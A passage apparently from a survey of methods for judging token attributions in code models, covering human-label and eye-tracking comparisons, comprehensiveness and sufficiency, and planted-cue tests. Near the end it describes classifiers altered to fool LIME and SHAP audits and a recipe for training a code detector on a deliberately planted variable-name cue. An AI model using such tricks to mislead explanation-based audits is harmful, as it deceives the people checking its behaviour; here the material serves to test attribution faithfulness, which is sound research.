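Kou and colleagues recommend replacement by BERT and state that it aligned best on both F1 and alpha for the top 5 and top 10 tokens. It did have the highest F1 in both cases, but input times gradient had a higher alpha for the top 10.

The averages also don't show how much the attention scores depend on the aggregation method. For CodeGen, the F1 of the top five tokens while reading was 9.0 per cent with the first layer and 28.6 per cent with the last. For InCoder, the first layer gave the best top-ten result of all twelve methods, at 57.8 per cent. Replacement by BERT was best for only two of the five models. A finding that attention does or doesn't match human judgement therefore applies only to the model and aggregation method tested.

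CodeParrot had the highest top-ten F1 of the six models, 60.8 per cent with last-layer attention. It also solved the fewest tasks, 3.6 per cent, so relying on the words that people mark evidently isn't enough to write correct code.

The replacement method's F1 was almost the same for all five models, between 50.8 and 52.3 per cent. One reason could be that the scores depend heavily on BERT, which picks the replacement words. BERT can often guess a word like "the" or "of" from the context. The prompt then stays the same, so the word scores zero for every code model. People don't mark such words either, so the method could agree with them because BERT can predict these words, with little contribution from the model being explained. Counting only the words that BERT changed would show how large this effect is.

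SHAP may have been at a disadvantage because Kou and colleagues ran it with 50 perturbations. Khati and colleagues estimate that KernelSHAP needs over 2,000 model runs even for 30 tokens. Sampling noise alone could have pushed some important words out of the top ten.

Only the two masking methods could be used on GPT-4. With replacement, its top-ten F1 was 46.0 per cent, the lowest of the six models, and Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may have developed a different way of reasoning. But with SHAP, GPT-4 had the highest F1, at 42.9 per cent. Because its rank depends on the method, these scores don't support a claim about how GPT-4 reasons.

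Kou and colleagues also examined 211 incorrect programs by CodeGen and GPT-4. They report that attribution patterns, such as a low score for a condition in the description, could explain 57 of the errors (27 per cent). In 25 of these, the right word scored high but the model still misinterpreted it. In the other 32 (15 per cent of all the errors), an important word scored low. The paper doesn't report how often important words score low when the program is correct, so the low scores in incorrect programs may be coincidental.

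In a user study, 22 students looked at eight tasks, with highlights on the ten words that SHAP, input times gradient or attention scored highest for CodeGen. They rated how well the highlights matched their own attention on a scale from 1 to 7. SHAP averaged 5.13, input times gradient 4.59 and attention 3.62. SHAP also did best on how well it explained the model's success or failure, and on whether participants would want to see it in practice. On the full set of tasks, however, SHAP agreed with the researchers' labels less than input times gradient did (41.1 against 49.2 per cent for CodeGen). Eight tasks are too few to settle why, but two groups of people can disagree about which highlights are plausible, and neither the students nor the researchers could see what the model depended on. After seeing the highlights, 14 of the 22 students still said they did not trust the model.

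### Where programmers look

Eye tracking records what people look at as they read, whereas marked words reflect what they think is important. Li, McMillan and colleagues used eye-tracking recordings of 27 programmers who had read and summarised 68 Java methods (*Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, 2024). Six models summarised the same methods: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 with and without example summaries, StarCoder, Code Llama and a small transformer called NCS.

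For the models, they used SHAP to score each input token's effect on each output token, added up the absolute scores, and averaged them over the pieces of each identifier. For the programmers, they counted and timed fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot). They then computed the rank correlation between human and model scores for each method.

The study found no general relationship. For any pairing of a model with a human measure, at most 22 per cent of the methods had a statistically significant correlation, or about 15 of 68. The significant correlations were often around 0.5 or −0.5. With a threshold of 5 per cent, chance alone would produce about three or four significant results in 68. But the tokens of a program are not independent, so the usual significance test probably finds too many. The quality of the summaries also did not depend measurably on agreement with the programmers'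 gaze.

The models agreed with each other much better. Correlations between any two of them were significant for 85 per cent of methods and averaged 0.55 to 0.76. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' shared transformer architecture. The masking might also explain it, because hiding an informative comment or breaking the syntax in the same place could affect any model similarly. Testing the models with a second attribution method would help separate the two explanations.

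A null result like this one could arise because the models use different parts of the code from people, because SHAP misreports what the models use, or because gaze is a poor measure of importance. People look longer at code that is hard to read, so a programmer might spend seconds on an unfamiliar method name and a fraction of a second on `+ 1`, even if the `+ 1` decides what the function does. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which CodeGen's attention did resemble programmers' gaze, but those programmers were answering questions about code instead of summarising it.

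### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Neither labels nor gaze involve the model's output, so they can only test plausibility. Masking scores test the output directly. Let $r$ be the set of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, $x_{\setminus r}$ the program without them, and $x_r$ those tokens alone:

$$\mathrm{Comp} = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus r}), \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = F(x) - F(x_r)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much the target score falls when the selected tokens are removed, so a high value is better. Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when only the selected tokens are kept, so a low value is better. In this example, a detector that responds to the bug gives `sum_list` a score of 0.9, and three attributions each select two tokens (all numbers are invented).

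| Selected tokens | Output without them | Comprehensiveness | Output on them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `+` and `1` on line 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| `range` and the `(` after it | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| `sub` and `total` on line 5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The first attribution is best on both measures. The second also has high comprehensiveness, but deleting `range(` leaves an unmatched bracket, so the broken syntax may have caused the drop to 0.3. All three sufficiency scores depend on the detector's output for two-token fragments, which are even less like real programs.

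Comprehensiveness also fails when cues repeat. For the detector that needs only two of the four occurrences of `subtotal`, an attribution that selects one of them gets a comprehensiveness of zero, even though it has identified the right name. Merging the scores of all occurrences before selecting tokens avoids this.

The result also depends on $k$. For text classifiers, *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) reports both measures at 2, 10 and 20 per cent of the tokens and includes a random attribution for comparison. For the 35 tokens of `sum_list`, these shares are about one, four and seven tokens. The random attribution is especially useful for code because deleting almost any four tokens leaves a program that does not parse.

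Sufficiency can be negative. *B-cos LM* (2025), which adapts text models to make them easier to explain, reports negative values and interprets them to mean that the model predicts more confidently from the important tokens alone. That may be right for sentences, but a detector that is more confident about the code fragment `+ 1` than about the whole function may just be erratic on inputs unlike its training data.

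In *How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?*, presented at the EASE conference in June 2026, Roy, Roy and Roy used both measures to compare seven explanation methods on four transformers. One was their own method, CoScoreX, which scores tokens by combining similar examples with information from the opposite class. They describe its results as "competitive and stable", particularly for sufficiency, where it found small sets of tokens that preserve the prediction. "Competitive" is a modest claim, given that they were testing their own method, and they list the scope of masking-based measures among the study's limitations. Models such as CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 motivated the comparison, so in 2026 such tests still concern models from 2020 and 2021.

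### Why these tests favour masking methods

With $k = 1$, comprehensiveness equals the leave-one-out score of the selected token. No other method can beat leave-one-out on this test, because leave-one-out selects the token whose deletion lowers the output most. Similarly, Khati and colleagues' greedy search optimises sufficiency directly, because it adds whichever token makes the prediction most probable from the fragment alone.

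Rawal and colleagues make the general argument for tabular data. Many tests generate altered inputs around the original and measure how well an explanation predicts the model's response. LIME fits its coefficients by minimising almost the same error on almost the same kind of altered input. For any such test, one can construct an explanation method that gets the best score by definition, and for particular choices of altered input, that method is LIME, SHAP or the plain gradient. A high score may then only mean that the method and the test remove features in the same way.

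The tests are still useful. If a developer asks what happens when the detector reads the function without `+ 1`, masking is the correct way to answer. But the tests cannot confirm that deletion is a good way to represent the absence of a loop bound. One can avoid this circularity by computing attributions by deletion and testing them with a different kind of change, such as repairs and renamings that produce valid programs.

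Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a measure that uses no altered inputs. It keeps only the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the real examples most similar in those features, and checks whether the model gives them the same label as the input being explained. For one diabetes prediction, AXE scored plain gradients at 0.4, LIME at 0.6, integrated gradients at 0.8 and SHAP at 1.0. With five neighbours, a difference of 0.2 is one neighbour, so this ranking alone means little.

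AXE is hard to apply to code because it needs features that mean the same thing in every example, as blood pressure does. "The 14th token" has no fixed meaning, so one would need features such as "calls `strcpy`". AXE also can't show whether the model's output depends on a feature, only whether the feature *predicts* the output. If most functions that call `memcpy` also have a variable called `buf`, both features can score well even if the detector ignores one of them.

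### Agreement between methods

Related attribution methods can highlight the same line because they share a weakness, so their agreement alone is not a good reason to trust the result. Saliency, input times gradient and integrated gradients all use the model's gradients, so an unrepresentative gradient can distort the results of all three. Xie and Al-Moubayed's three methods, for example, agreed with each other considerably better than with the measured effects.

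Disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, either. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau proved for a simple attention-based network that attention-based and post-hoc explanations give quite different results. Methods can disagree because they measure different things, as leave-one-out and Shapley values do, rather than because of noise or faulty software. WheaCha's comparison of rankings also suggested this. Software engineering researchers have studied such disagreements since at least 2022, when Roy, Laberge and colleagues examined explanations of defect predictions in *Why Don’t XAI Techniques Agree?*

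Two attribution methods can have similar average scores without highlighting the same lines. With CodeBERT trained on BigVul, AttnLRP and integrated gradients both had an alignment of 0.114. They may have highlighted the same lines, or different wrong lines in every function. Comparing their rankings function by function would show which.

### Models with a planted cue

The most convincing test uses a model whose correct attribution is known in advance. Rawal and colleagues used credit and criminal justice classifiers that relied on a single protected feature, such as gender or race. Following an existing attack, they altered the classifiers so that LIME or SHAP would attribute their predictions to an unrelated feature. The classifiers still relied on the protected feature for real data, but responded differently to the artificial inputs that these methods generate.

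They then checked whether measures of explanation quality scored explanations that named the protected feature higher than ones that named the unrelated features. AXE did so for all ten altered classifiers. A measure similar to comprehensiveness, which perturbs the most important feature, failed for three. Another, which perturbs the least important features, failed for seven. So a model designed to fool a masking method can also fool the test of that method. Someone auditing a credit decision cares about how the classifier treats real applicants, even if it also responds to the unrelated features on artificial inputs.

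For a code model, a planted cue could work as follows:

1. Make two copies of each training function, with the same variable called `acc` in one and `res` in the other.
2. Label every copy with `acc` "buggy" and every copy with `res` "not buggy", whether or not there is a bug. Nothing else in the code then predicts the label.
3. Train a detector on these copies and swap the names in new functions. If the label flips nearly every time, the detector depends on the name.
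4. Run each attribution method on the new functions and count how often the planted name ranks first, compared with random scores.

Deliberately wrong labels help separate faithfulness from plausibility. A method that highlights `+ 1` to explain this detector's output is wrong, even if the highlight looks sensible. The planted name should have about as many tokens as its neighbours and appear in varying positions. Otherwise, a method could succeed by favouring long names or early tokens. Scores also have to be merged over all occurrences of the name, since the detector may need only one.

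Existing detectors allow a weaker version of this test. Rahman and colleagues changed three names in their C function, and a method that gives those names almost no weight has missed a known cause, even though nobody knows the full list of causes. The irrelevant text that Vitale and colleagues inserted into prompts allows the opposite check, of whether a method gives weight to text that should not matter.

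An attribution method that fails on a planted cue is hard to defend, but passing is weak evidence that it works on real detectors. The detector in this design depends on only one name, while real detectors probably combine many weak cues. A method that finds a single strong cue may still divide the credit incorrectly among several weak ones.
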